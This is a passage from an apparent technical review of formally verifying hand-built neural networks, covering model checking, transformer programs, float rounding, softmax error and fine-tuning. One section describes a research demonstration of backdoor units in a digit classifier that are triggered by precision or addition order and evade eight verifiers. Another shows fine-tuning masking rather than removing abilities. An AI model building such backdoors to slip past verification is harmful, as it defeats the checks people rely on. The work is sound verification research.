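Storm, a model checker, computes such probabilities from the model rather than estimating them from simulated runs. Suppose a robot on ice tries to step onto the goal. It succeeds with probability 0.8, falls into a hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is and tries again. If *p* is the probability that it ever reaches the goal, then p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so *p* is about 0.889. A larger model has one such equation for each state the policy can reach, and Storm solves these equations to within a small numerical error.

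In all 18 runs on small planning problems, the first network reached the highest possible probability of success, but that probability isn't always high. In Frozen Lake, a slippery 4×4 grid with four holes, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so even a provably optimal network fails about 18 percent of the time.

The fuel requirement that one edit broke came from a different set of six runs. A taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. The original network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. The edit raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4 percent but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0.

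These numbers are consistent because accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches. The edited network was wrong in at most about 110 of 6,880 states, but one wrong action on the taxi's actual route can violate the requirement. Conversely, two networks for the ordinary taxi task chose an optimal action in only 39 percent of the states and still completed both jobs with certainty.

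A result from the model checker covers only the situations in the model. Gross gave the taxi a third job in tests of the six networks for the ordinary task. Four of them completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The two-job results were correct, but the third job begins in states that the two-job requirement doesn't cover.

The model must also match the real environment, and it can't be too large. The largest one here had 16,496 states. When a network chooses an action that isn't available, the checking software replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. The guarantee therefore applies to the network together with this rule, so a real controller would have to include the rule too.

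### Programs for transformers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify no transformer. For transformers, automatic proofs have so far mostly concerned the programs that describe them. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, check programs in C-RASP, the variant of RASP that *Counting Like Transformers* compiles into transformers with softmax attention. A C-RASP program consists of yes-or-no rules and counts of how often a rule has held so far. This one recognizes correctly nested square brackets:

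opens = number of "[" so far
closes = number of "]" so far
violation = (opens < closes)
nested = (no violation so far) and (opens = closes)

The input "[]][" has equal numbers of both brackets, but the program rejects it:

| Position | 1: [ | 2: ] | 3: ] | 4: [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation | no | no | yes | no |
| nested | no | yes | no | no |

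Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems. Each count becomes a running total that increases by 1 at each step where the rule holds. They then use Kind2, a model checker for Lustre, to try to prove that a given condition holds at every step for every input, whatever its length. If the condition can fail, Kind2 returns an input that makes it fail.

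A simple program can serve as the specification for another, with the condition that the two always agree. Jiang and colleagues used this to find small programs equivalent to a given one. A search proposes a program, Kind2 compares it with the original, and any input on which they differ goes back into the search. With a limit of five minutes, this produced a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 test languages. For nested brackets, it took 21 rounds and about 42 seconds of checking. When the search had only examples to go by, its best program for brackets was wrong on 0.5 percent of the test strings.

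The method can't always succeed, because no procedure can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input. Kind2 may therefore run indefinitely without returning an answer.

A proof about a program applies to a network's weights only if the compiler translates the program correctly and the hardware carries out the resulting calculation accurately enough. For C-RASP, there is a proof that the translation is correct, but it concerns idealized transformers. Jiang and colleagues note the same restriction for existing translations from transformers to programs, and their own tool produces no weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that a class of programs in the related language D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP, so Kind2 could in principle check those programs as well. But nobody in this work has taken a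 program from a Kind2 proof to a running transformer with a guarantee at every step. For very small compiled transformers, it is easier to run the network on every input, as with the 340 possible inputs of `frac_prevs`.

### Why these proofs are cheap

Proving things about ReLU networks is hard in general. Each unit is either on, when it outputs its total, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear formulas. But 192 units have 2¹⁹² combinations of on and off, and every known method needs an enormous amount of time in the worst case. This is true even if all weights are −1, 0 or 1, so small whole-number weights alone don't make a network easy to verify.

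| Method | Network | Domain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Routing | 2³² addresses | 23 s |
| Dynamic programming | Card numbers | 10¹⁶ strings | 0.1 s |
| Template check | Sudoku | 9⁸¹ filled grids | under 1 s |
| SMT solver | Chess | all allowed boards | 63 s |
| Points where lines bend | Income tax | incomes up to $2 million | under 5 s |
| State search | Gene finder | DNA of any length | under 1 s |
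| Induction | Shortest paths | graphs of any size | 2 s |

The certificates take little computation because the networks use very few of the possible combinations. The card-number network has 192 hidden units, but only 145 states occur. Zero weights make parts of the input irrelevant, such as the last 12 bits of an address. Whole-number weights give many different inputs exactly the same sums, so dynamic programming can merge them. Training would more likely produce weights such as 0.3172, with slightly different values for every digit and position. Two strings would then hardly ever have the same sums, and the list of states could grow toward 10¹⁶. Small whole numbers also make it easy to rule out rounding errors.

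The rest of the saving comes from knowing the design. Someone has to notice that a Sudoku unit can detect a missing digit, or that closeness is a distance counted backwards. This was fairly easy for the 25 networks that Claude wrote from new specifications and that passed as exact, because they all do familiar tasks and enumeration or dynamic programming was enough to certify them. A network with a more original design might need a new proof, even if all its weights were small whole numbers.

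### What random tests miss

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives an idea of how much certificates add to ordinary testing. They altered a weight by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. Tests with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of 567 faulty copies (7.4 percent), while the certificates gave a verdict on every copy.

| Network | Faulty copies out of 200 | Faulty copies that the tests missed |
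|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-logic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card numbers | 51 | 12 |

A route with a 20-bit prefix covers only about one address in a million, so a test of 20,000 random addresses would miss it 98 percent of the time. Random tests would probably miss some faults with card numbers too, because extreme totals are very rare. Only a string of sixteen zeros has a total of 0, so random tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only this total.

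The 7.4 percent figure isn't an estimate of how many real mistakes would escape testing. The one mistake in the original networks, a wrong constant in the weekday network, made every answer wrong, so a single test would have exposed it. A mistake in a rarely used table entry would be more like the altered routing weights.

### Outside the domain

Outside their domains, the networks return an answer without any warning, but in most cases a simple check can catch this:

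| Network | Input outside the domain | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | February 30 | some weekday | is the date real? |
| Gene finder | a letter other than A, C, G or T | "not in a gene" | are all letters allowed? |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | an atom with too many bonds | 0 hydrogen atoms | do the bonds exceed the atom's limit? |
| Sudoku | a grid with empty cells | "invalid" | are all 81 cells filled? |
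| Income tax | more than $2 million | a growing error | is the income in range? |

For the arithmetic-logic unit and the routing and card-number networks, every properly encoded input belongs to the domain, so only the encoding needs to be checked. For example, exactly one of the ten inputs for each digit must be 1, and the rest must be 0.

The tax network can go wrong abruptly. It has separate units for single and joint filers, and it switches off the set that doesn't apply by subtracting a constant that represents $3 million. For a single filer, the units for joint filers start to turn on at an income of $3,029,200, which is $3 million plus the standard deduction for couples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted this amount exactly.

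Some checks can be built into the network. In the shortest-path network, for example, flagging an answer of 4,096 takes only one extra unit, ReLU(output − 4,095). Other checks belong in the code that calls the network, and that code must also be correct. The date check needs the full leap-year rule to reject February 29, 1900, but accept February 29, 2000, and that rule is also one of the harder parts of what the weekday network computes.

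## Rounding and softmax in the running network

The certificates above use whole numbers or exact fractions, but a running network rounds. In float32, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 if the hardware adds from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and rounds back to 2²⁴. In the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1, which is correct, and double precision gives 1 in either order. A proof over the real numbers doesn't account for format or order. The author of a network often can't control the order, since it can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once.

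### Networks that failed after verification

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a finished proof wrong. They used MIPVerify, a tool that checks whether small changes to an image can alter a network's classification of it. The tool declares the network robust for that image if it proves that no permitted change can do so. Jia and Rinard trained one small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10. For each network, they picked 32 images for which the tool had declared it robust. They darkened each image until it only just passed the tool's check, and had the tool find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. Then they added random noise of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range.

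They did this for five ways of computing the networks' convolutions (layers that apply the same weights to every patch of an image), 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a permitted image that the network classified differently, although the tool had ruled this out. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 cases with each of the other four methods.

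Images this close to the limit are rare, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often rounding matters in ordinary use. But a guarantee for every input has to include them. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger range of changes than one claims, to allow for rounding, guarantees nothing unless the proof also accounts for rounding in both the verifier and the network.

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even these verifiers bound only the output of an ideal network with exact arithmetic. To show this, they added a unit to a digit classifier that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and connected it so that a result of 0 changes the classifications. The network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 percent in float32. Other versions of the network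 are sensitive to the order of addition. On a graphics card, one scored 98.11 percent when it received ten images at a time and 0.11 percent when it received them one by one.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition. The usual method is to track a lower and an upper bound for every sum and round both outward. These bounds contain the running network's output if the verifier adds in the same order and format as the hardware. If it uses another order, the actual output can fall outside them. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

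Nobody would build such a unit by accident, so this is mainly a danger with weights from an untrusted source. Very few orders of addition trigger the hardest backdoor, so it didn't activate in any of the eight environments tested, and testing would probably have missed it too.

### When float32 makes no rounding errors

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid these problems for most of their networks by proving that no rounding takes place. Their float-safety theorem extends the earlier argument for whole-number weights to short binary fractions such as 0.75 and −1.25. Both of these are multiples of 1/4. With whole-number inputs, all the products and sums are multiples of 1/4 too, so they lie on a grid with a spacing of 1/4. In general, if a layer's inputs are multiples of 2⁻ᵃ and its weights are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, its products are multiples of 2⁻ᵃ × 2⁻ᵏ, and this is the spacing of the grid. The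 bias must lie on the same grid. For each unit, one then calculates

M = (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|) / spacing

If M is at most 2²⁴ for every unit and every input in the domain, the float32 network gives the same results as exact arithmetic. Suppose a unit has weights 0.75 and −1.25, a bias of 0.5, and whole-number inputs up to 100. Counted in quarters, the largest terms are 300, 500 and 2, so M is at most 802.

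Rounding leaves the sum unchanged because each partial sum, whatever the order of addition, is a whole number of grid steps and no larger than M, and float32 represents all these numbers exactly. ReLU and taking a maximum add no error, so the layer's outputs also lie on the grid and the same proof applies to the next layer. The grid spacing must also stay within float32's exponent range, but none of these networks comes near that limit.

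The theorem uses absolute values because a sum can become too large partway through even when its final value is small. For example, the planted unit's correct result is 1, but its M is 2²⁵ + 1, so a float-safety check would reject the unit.

The constructed networks stay well within the limit on M. The last layer of the weekday network works in sixteenths and has an M of 1,297,920, less than 8 percent of the limit. In the network that measures distances in a maze, M grows by at most 12 with each step, so the proof holds for up to 1,398,101 steps.

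### When rounding is unavoidable

A weight of 0.01 doesn't fit this scheme. Float32 stores it as 5,368,709/2²⁹, so the grid would need a spacing of 2⁻²⁹, and any term larger than 1/32 would already exceed 2²⁴ steps. For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error layer by layer. If ε is the largest possible error in each of a layer's inputs *h*, the error in its outputs is at most

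|W|ε + γ(|W|(|h| + ε) + |b|)

The first part is the error carried over from the previous layer. The second is the new rounding error, where γ is about n/2²⁴ for a unit that adds *n* terms, including the bias. This standard bound from numerical analysis holds for any order of addition. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final error bound, rounding can't change the decision.

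The Roman numeral network needs this bound because it computes values in hundreds, so a final I adds 0.01. Its first two steps use only small whole numbers, so the float-safety theorem covers them. The last step adds 33 terms, which makes γ about two millionths and allows an error of somewhat less than 0.01 for a numeral worth a few thousand. A check of all numerals from 1 to 3,999 gives a largest possible error of 0.0088, including the error from storing the weights. The answer is the nearest whole number, so an error would have to reach 0.5, about 57 times that maximum, to change it.

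The tax network has no such margin, because its output is the amount of tax and every rounding error changes the answer. Most of the lost precision comes from the $3 million constant that switches off the units for the wrong filing status. The network adds this constant back for the right status, so it has to round numbers of that size. With PyTorch's order of addition, the error was at most 18 cents at any whole-dollar income, far below the proven bound of $1.90. For the five new tax schedules, the proven bounds are between $0.94 and $2.63, also far above the measured errors. Four of these five networks therefore passed the one-dollar test without a proof that they meet it in every order of addition.

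Jia and Rinard suggest removing small errors instead of just bounding them. If every exact result is a multiple of some step size, and the error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. A network can do this after every layer, so errors don't build up.

### Settings that invalidate the proofs

Both results need at least float32 precision and rounding to the nearest number in every operation, which several common ways of speeding up a network don't provide:

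| Setting | What it changes |
|---|---|
| TF32 | matrix units on some graphics cards shorten float32 inputs to 11 significant binary digits |
| 16-bit autocast | the software runs parts of the network in float16 or bfloat16 |
| Fast-math | the compiler may rearrange calculations and use lower precision |
| Winograd or FFT convolution | the hardware computes different intermediate values from those in the proof |

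Changing the order of addition is harmless by itself, since the proofs cover every order. But Winograd and FFT (fast Fourier transform) convolution don't simply add up the products of weights and inputs, so the proof for the chess network, for example, holds only if the software computes its convolution directly.

The maze network shows what happens in shorter formats. For each cell, it keeps running counts that grow with every step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran it on a corridor of 40 cells:

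| Format | Whole numbers exact up to | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 256 | 88 |
| float16 | 2,048 | 684 |
| float32 | 16,777,216 | none in 3,000 steps |

At the goal end of the corridor, one of these counts grows by 3 per step after the first few steps. At step 684 it reaches 2,049, which float16 can't represent. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even integers, so it fails earlier, when the count reaches 261 at step 88. All the distances in this short corridor are settled after about 40 steps, so further steps should make no difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted failures between steps 64 and 90 and between steps 512 and 700, but worked out the exact cause only after the run.

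The shortest-path network fails immediately in both formats. After an edge of length 5, the closeness should be 4,096 − 5 = 4,091. Float16 rounds this to 4,092 and bfloat16 to 4,096, so the distance comes out as 4 or 0 instead of 5. A single test would expose this, but a short test of the maze network in float16 would show no error.

### The error that softmax adds

Softmax is a further source of error in a transformer, even in exact arithmetic, because it gives a small share of attention to unselected positions. The effect depends on how far the selected positions' scores exceed the others, and on how many unselected positions there are.

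Counting gives a simple formula. In Tracr's counting head, the beginning-of-sequence token has the same score as the *w* selected tokens. Suppose that this score is higher by *g* than the scores of *m* unselected tokens. The special token's share of the attention is then

x = 1 / (1 + w + m·e⁻ᵍ)

The MLP that follows computes 1/x − 1, which equals w + m·e⁻ᵍ instead of the correct count w. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives w as long as m·e⁻ᵍ is less than 0.5.

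| Lead *g* | Unselected tokens allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 11,013 |
| 20 | about 243 million |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ |

A lead of 10 is thus enough for a text of about 11,000 tokens but not for a book. The factor of 100 that Lindner and colleagues use by default gives a lead of 100, so no real input is long enough to cause an error. In float32, adding e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 changes nothing, so the head behaves as if it used hard attention.

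The softmax leak therefore can't explain why the builder of the SHA-256 transformer found Tracr's networks unusable above about 400 tokens. A more likely cause is that the MLPs have to distinguish very similar shares. Lower-precision number formats make this harder. For example, counts of 249 and 250 give shares of 1/250 and 1/251, which bfloat16 rounds to the same number, so no later layer can distinguish them.

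When a head has to fetch a value from one particular position, its lead depends on how the network encodes positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, compares four methods for up to N positions:

| Encoding of positions | Length of the code | Lead of the right position |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension per position | N | 1 |
| Nearly perpendicular vectors | grows with log N | slightly less than 1 |
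| Points on a parabola | 2 | 1 |
| Normalized vector (x, 1, −x, −1) | 4 | shrinks as positions grow |

A constant lead is easy to enlarge by multiplying all the scores, as Tracr does. The shrinking lead is a bigger problem. At position 100, the right position scores 4 and its neighbor only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ less. Adjacent float32 numbers just below 4 are more than ten times that far apart, so both scores round to 4, and even hard attention would fail.

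### Simulating hard attention with softmax

With any fixed lead, the count is wrong once the input is long enough. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) relates such failures to a theorem that Hahn proved in 2020. The theorem covers softmax transformers whose weights don't depend on the input length *n*, whose position codes are bounded, and whose other operations have a limited slope. In such a transformer, changing one token changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*. So for parity, where changing one bit reverses the answer, the outputs for "odd" and "even" get closer as inputs get longer. Eventually, a later component that expects a clear 0 or 1 can't use them.

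One way around this is to make the scores grow with the length of the input, either by multiplying them by *n* or by using position codes that grow. Suppose a head must find the latest position so far with a certain property. Yang and colleagues' construction amounts to giving position *j* a score of 6n + 3j if it has the property and 3j otherwise. With four tokens, the last one looks back as follows:

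| Position *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | yes | no | yes | no |
| Score | 27 | 6 | 33 | 12 |
| Share of attention | 0.0025 | almost 0 | 0.9975 | almost 0 |

The bonus of 6n is always larger than any difference in 3j, so a position with the property beats every position without it. Among those with the property, each step to the right adds 3. If the head fetches values that are 0 or 1, Yang and colleagues prove that its output differs from that of hard attention by at most 4e⁻³, or about 0.2, at any length. Two ReLU units then remove the error:

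2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4)

This is exactly 0 if *x* is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if *x* is at least 3/4. Every later layer therefore starts from exact values, as in Giannou and colleagues' looped computer.

With this method, Yang and colleagues show that softmax transformers can simulate every masked transformer whose hard attention picks a single position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* matched these transformers with its variant of RASP, so programs in that language now have softmax counterparts. In a similar construction for counting, one head computes the average, a parabolic lookup turns this into a count with an error of less than 1/4, and an MLP makes the comparison. For hard attention that averages over tied positions, the simulation is in general only approximate, because the values needn't come from a finite set and there may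 be nothing to round them to.

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, and growing scores need more precision. For 10,000 tokens, the scores in the example reach 90,000, which exceeds the float16 maximum of 65,504. Bfloat16 numbers around 90,000 are 512 apart, so about 170 neighboring positions would have the same score, and the head would average over the positions among them that have the property instead of picking the latest. Float32 can represent these scores exactly up to about 1.86 million tokens.

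## Whether gradient descent finds and keeps a constructed solution

The certificates and rounding bounds above apply to one fixed set of weights, so they no longer apply if an engineer trains the network further. This matters for hybrid networks, because much of their appeal is that the trained parts can keep learning. The first question, though, is whether training would have found the same solution by itself, since there would be little reason to construct a network that gradient descent reliably finds.

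### Trained networks with the same layout

For ten of their tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks with the same layout as the constructed ones. For most tasks they tried three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), two widths, and training with and without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They chose the combination that did best on held-out examples, used it to train networks from three random starts, and tested each trained network once.

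| Task | Training data | Test data | Accuracy of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | 10.2 million numbers | new numbers | 49–51% (guessing gives 50) |
| Roman numerals | half of 1–3,999 | the other half | 96–97% |
| Roman numerals | 1–999 | 1,000–3,999 | 0% |
| Distances in a maze | mazes up to 10×10 | new 10×10 mazes | 98.6–99.7% |
| Distances in a maze | mazes up to 10×10 | 30×30 mazes | at most 0.15% |
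| Routing | 3,000 addresses | 200,000 addresses | 98.2–98.5% |
| White king in check | 20,000 boards | 20,000 new boards | 89% |
| Sudoku | newly generated grids | new grids | 100% |

The constructed networks get everything in this table right, but they had an advantage because the language model that wrote them had read the rule, while the trained networks were given only examples. The comparison therefore measures what examples leave out when a rule exists. It doesn't show whether writing networks could replace training where nobody knows the rule.

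The networks trained on card numbers learned nothing, even when they were four times as wide or when training started with numbers in which only the last two digits varied. The maze networks learned something, but only for mazes of the size they had trained on. A maze network repeats the same step, and larger mazes need more repetitions, so small errors probably build up. The results in the table come from networks four times as wide as the constructed one. At the original width, where exact weights are known to exist, trained networks got only 25 to 52 percent of the cells right even in 10×10 mazes.

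The Sudoku result shows why such failures should be interpreted cautiously. The team had earlier claimed that gradient descent cannot find this rule. The best setting was only 60 percent accurate after 8,000 steps, but the team withdrew the claim when all six final networks were perfect on every test grid after 30,000 steps. Routing may also have needed only more data, since an earlier, untuned network reached 100 percent accuracy with ten to a hundred times as many examples.

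Comparisons on games support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude wrote networks for five simple games and control tasks, each in a single reply and without tools. In four of the five, the median written network beat a network of the same layout trained for 100,000 steps with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Takehi and colleagues also used. The full training runs lasted 5 or 10 million steps, so this result shows a head start, not necessarily a better final network. For the unpublished puzzle games, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* found that the written networks' layouts failed when trained from scratch. The writers learned from the source code about situations that never came up in the practice levels.

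### Inputs that training never activates

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort the failures into five groups and have theorems for only two of them. One theorem concerns inputs that are always zero in the training data. Suppose a weight connects input xₖ to a hidden unit. Its gradient for one example is

δ × xₖ

where δ is the amount by which the error would change if the unit's total went up slightly. If xₖ is zero in every example, the gradient is always zero and training never adjusts the weight. It keeps its random starting value, or a shrunken version of it if there is weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, for example, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99999, which leaves 74 percent of it after 30,000 steps. More examples of the same kind make no difference.

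This happened to the weekday network. The year's leading digits have separate inputs, and some of these are never active for dates from 1900 to 2099. For a date in 1850, the network therefore adds leftover random weights to its sums. The theorem covers the most common training methods, except a variant of the Adam optimizer that adds weight decay to the gradient.

To test whether the encoding was to blame, the team also trained a network that receives the century as a single number, which is active for every date. It did even worse on other centuries, with 0.6 to 2.9 percent correct, far below the 14 percent expected from guessing. One simple explanation is that this network treats all earlier centuries like the 1900s and all later ones like the 2000s. Because the calendar shifts from century to century, that rule gives the wrong weekday for all the other centuries between 1600 and 2399.

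The theorem's other half explains why a better encoding isn't enough. If two rules agree on all the training data, no learner can tell from the data which one is right. For example, suppose an income tax network is trained on incomes up to $500,000. One tax schedule might continue at 35 percent above that, while another might switch to 37 percent at $624,000. At an income of $1,624,000 the two differ by $20,000, so any answer is wrong by at least $10,000 for one of them. This limit applies to anything that learns from examples, including people. Nine untuned tax networks with this training range all underestimated the tax above $500,000, with an average error of $30,800.

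The failure on Roman numerals looks similar, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The letter M occurs in training, because 900 is CM, but no training numeral starts with M. Every input is therefore active at some point, while the important combinations are missing.

### Checksums that give the gradient nothing to follow

The other theorem concerns checks like the one for card numbers. Choosing whether to double each of the 16 digits gives a family of 65,536 checksums, including the Luhn check, which doubles every other digit. Knowing any fifteen digits of a random number doesn't change the chance that it is valid, because exactly one of the ten possible values for the missing digit makes it valid. Gradient descent often makes its first progress using partial clues, such as a digit that makes one answer more likely, but these checksums provide none.

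Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this into a statement about gradients. The gradient of the squared error is the difference between two terms. One of them is the same for every checksum in the family. The other measures how well the checksum's answers match the ways in which the network's output can change, and only this term carries information about the right checksum. But the answers of different checksums have almost nothing in common. If two of them treat *k* digits differently and at least one digit alike, the covariance of their answers is

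0.05 × 0.2ᵏ

For *k* = 8, this is about 0.00000013, compared with 0.09 for a checksum with itself. No single pattern can match many nearly unrelated sets of answers, so in a large group of checksums that differ in enough positions, the informative term is tiny for almost all of them and shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. Whatever the network's current weights, the gradient is practically the same for all these checksums, so it can't lead the network to the right one.

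This limits gradient descent, but not learning in general. Each valid number gives one linear equation, modulo 10, about which digits the scheme doubles, so a program that solves such equations could work out the scheme from a few dozen valid numbers. The network's layout isn't the cause either, since the same hidden units can represent every checksum in the family.

The theorem also doesn't prove that training must fail on the Luhn check. It applies to typical members of a family and to uniformly random digits, but the team trained on one particular checksum and a balanced mix of valid and invalid numbers. They also trained a network on uniformly random digits with squared error, as the theorem assumes. That network's scores separated valid from invalid numbers no better than chance.

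### Procedures that transformers can carry out but don't learn

Shaw and colleagues found a similar gap for parity when they compared trained transformers with compiled programs. They trained several kinds of transformers on sequences of up to 20 bits and tested them on 21 to 40 bits. The trained networks generalized only to longer sequences that contained no more ones than the training sequences did. The one-layer program that counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd behaves the same way. Networks with enough layers could in principle have learned the looping program, which passes the parity along the sequence and works at any length.

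The loop needs far fewer rules than the lookup program, so training evidently didn't favor the shorter program, though it may have favored the one with fewer layers. The compiled network handles the SCAN commands without error, but trained networks did poorly on the difficult test sets, even with 256 layers to read the command and 256 to write the actions.

Training can find the loop with much more supervision. Shaw and colleagues ran the program, recorded every intermediate value and trained only the MLP to reproduce these values, with all other weights compiled. The network then learned a solution that worked at every tested length for the version of the loop that looks at the immediate left neighbor. With a version that uses absolute positions, the network still failed beyond 20 bits, because nothing in the training data involves position 21.

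They could predict both outcomes without training anything, by removing every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference on the training set. The resulting program, called the minimal program, failed on the same inputs as the trained network. This kind of training requires already having the program, so it can't replace construction.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, trained graph networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, at least 128 times on each of several textbook algorithms. On graphs larger than those in training, average accuracy was 95 percent for breadth-first search, which explores all neighbors at once, and 12 percent for depth-first search, which follows one path and then backtracks. The training data included records of each algorithm's intermediate steps, which are longer and more complicated for depth-first search. But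 lengthening the records for breadth-first search lowered its accuracy only to 93 percent, and simplifying those for depth-first search left its accuracy at 12 percent. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent is best at learning shallow procedures with many parallel steps, which would also fit the parity result.

Even a trained network that gives the right answers may not work like the compiled one. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm into a network and compared its attention patterns with those of a trained network that was about 87 percent accurate. The patterns were slightly similar in the first few steps and then diverged.

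One exception appears in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), which studies a single transformer layer that has to learn from labeled examples in its input. The paper constructs weights with which the layer carries out one step of a standard learning method, and proves that training leads to approximately the same form. One coefficient gets close to its constructed value of 1 but doesn't reach it. The difference hardly matters for this task, but the trained layer could not be certified as exact.

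### Construction as a starting point for training

Towell and Shavlik's 1994 method, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), starts training from compiled rules. In 2016, Bunel and colleagues did the same with compiled programs and called it adaptive neural compilation.

In this approach, the compiled solution is a first guess that training can change. This is sensible if the rules are incomplete or partly wrong and success is measured by the final network's performance. But for assurance, the part that has been proved correct must stay the same or change only in ways that keep the proof valid.

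### What compression changed

The compression experiment by Lindner and colleagues is a mild test of this, because it freezes all the compiled weights. Gradient descent adjusts only an added matrix, W, which squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network multiplies by W whenever it writes to the stream and by the transpose of W whenever it reads from it. The loss penalizes differences from the original network's final output and, with equal weight, differences at every layer, so training directly pushes W toward preserving the original computation.

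The `frac_prevs` network, which computes the fraction of x's so far, shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy, but got worse with fewer than 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that the variables the program needs mostly had their own dimensions, and that the codes for the letters a, b and c, which it doesn't need, were gone.

The compressed network for `sort_unique` sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same vectors as the compiled network's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The difference came from `target_pos`, the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network has a separate dimension for every place, while the compressed one apparently stored the place as a single number.

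The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network correctly. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a chance to study how networks tend to store information. For a proof it is only a setback, because an argument that relies on separate dimensions for each place would fail, and an accuracy test would hardly detect the change.

### Fine-tuning a compiled counter

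Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used Tracr to compile a network that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned the compiled weights to count the letter b instead. They first had to add a little random noise to the weights, because the many zeros in a compiled network made training unstable. The noise was too small to affect accuracy, but it meant that fine-tuning started from weights slightly different from the compiled ones.

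In some runs, the training strings contained a misleading correlation, a fixed difference between the number of b's and the number of a's. If there is always one more b than a, the network can count the a's as before and add 1. This gives the right answer for "aabbb", but for "abbbb" it gives 2 instead of 4.

| Learning rate | Strings in fine-tuning | Accuracy at counting b, fixed difference | Accuracy at counting b, no fixed difference |
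|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no fixed difference | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | always a fixed difference | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | no fixed difference | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | always a fixed difference | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | no fixed difference | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.001 | always a fixed difference | 94.3% | 2.2% |

The networks used the shortcut whenever it was available. A network that was almost always wrong on other strings would have scored 98.3 percent on a test with strings like those in training.

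After fine-tuning on the correlated strings at a learning rate of 0.01, the network counted the a's correctly in only 4 percent of strings without the fixed difference. But its attention still went to the a's, and deleting a single well-chosen weight could raise its accuracy at counting them by more than 60 percentage points. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had left the old procedure in place and added a small "wrapper" that changed its result. A little more training on the original task restored the ability, even at a learning rate of 0.0001. This retraining failed to restore it when the network had been fine-tuned at a rate of 0.1.

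How much of a compiled solution survives fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. In another compiled network, the first block sorted the tokens and the last block read off one position in the sorted order. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this network to read a different position. A learning rate of 0.0001 changed the reading but not the sorting. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting, and the network did much worse on the new task.

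They were mainly concerned with trained language models, where fine-tuning is supposed to remove dangerous abilities. They trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. With one method, only 12 percent of the stories had a twist after fine-tuning, but 30 steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56 percent. A model never trained on twists also started at 12 percent and reached 31 percent in the same number of steps. That model had caught up after 3,000 steps, so the hidden ability mainly made relearning faster.

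A guarantee for a constructed part concerns its output. The fine-tuned counter's output was wrong, so such a guarantee no longer held, even though the old procedure survived somewhere inside.

### When training leaves a solution alone

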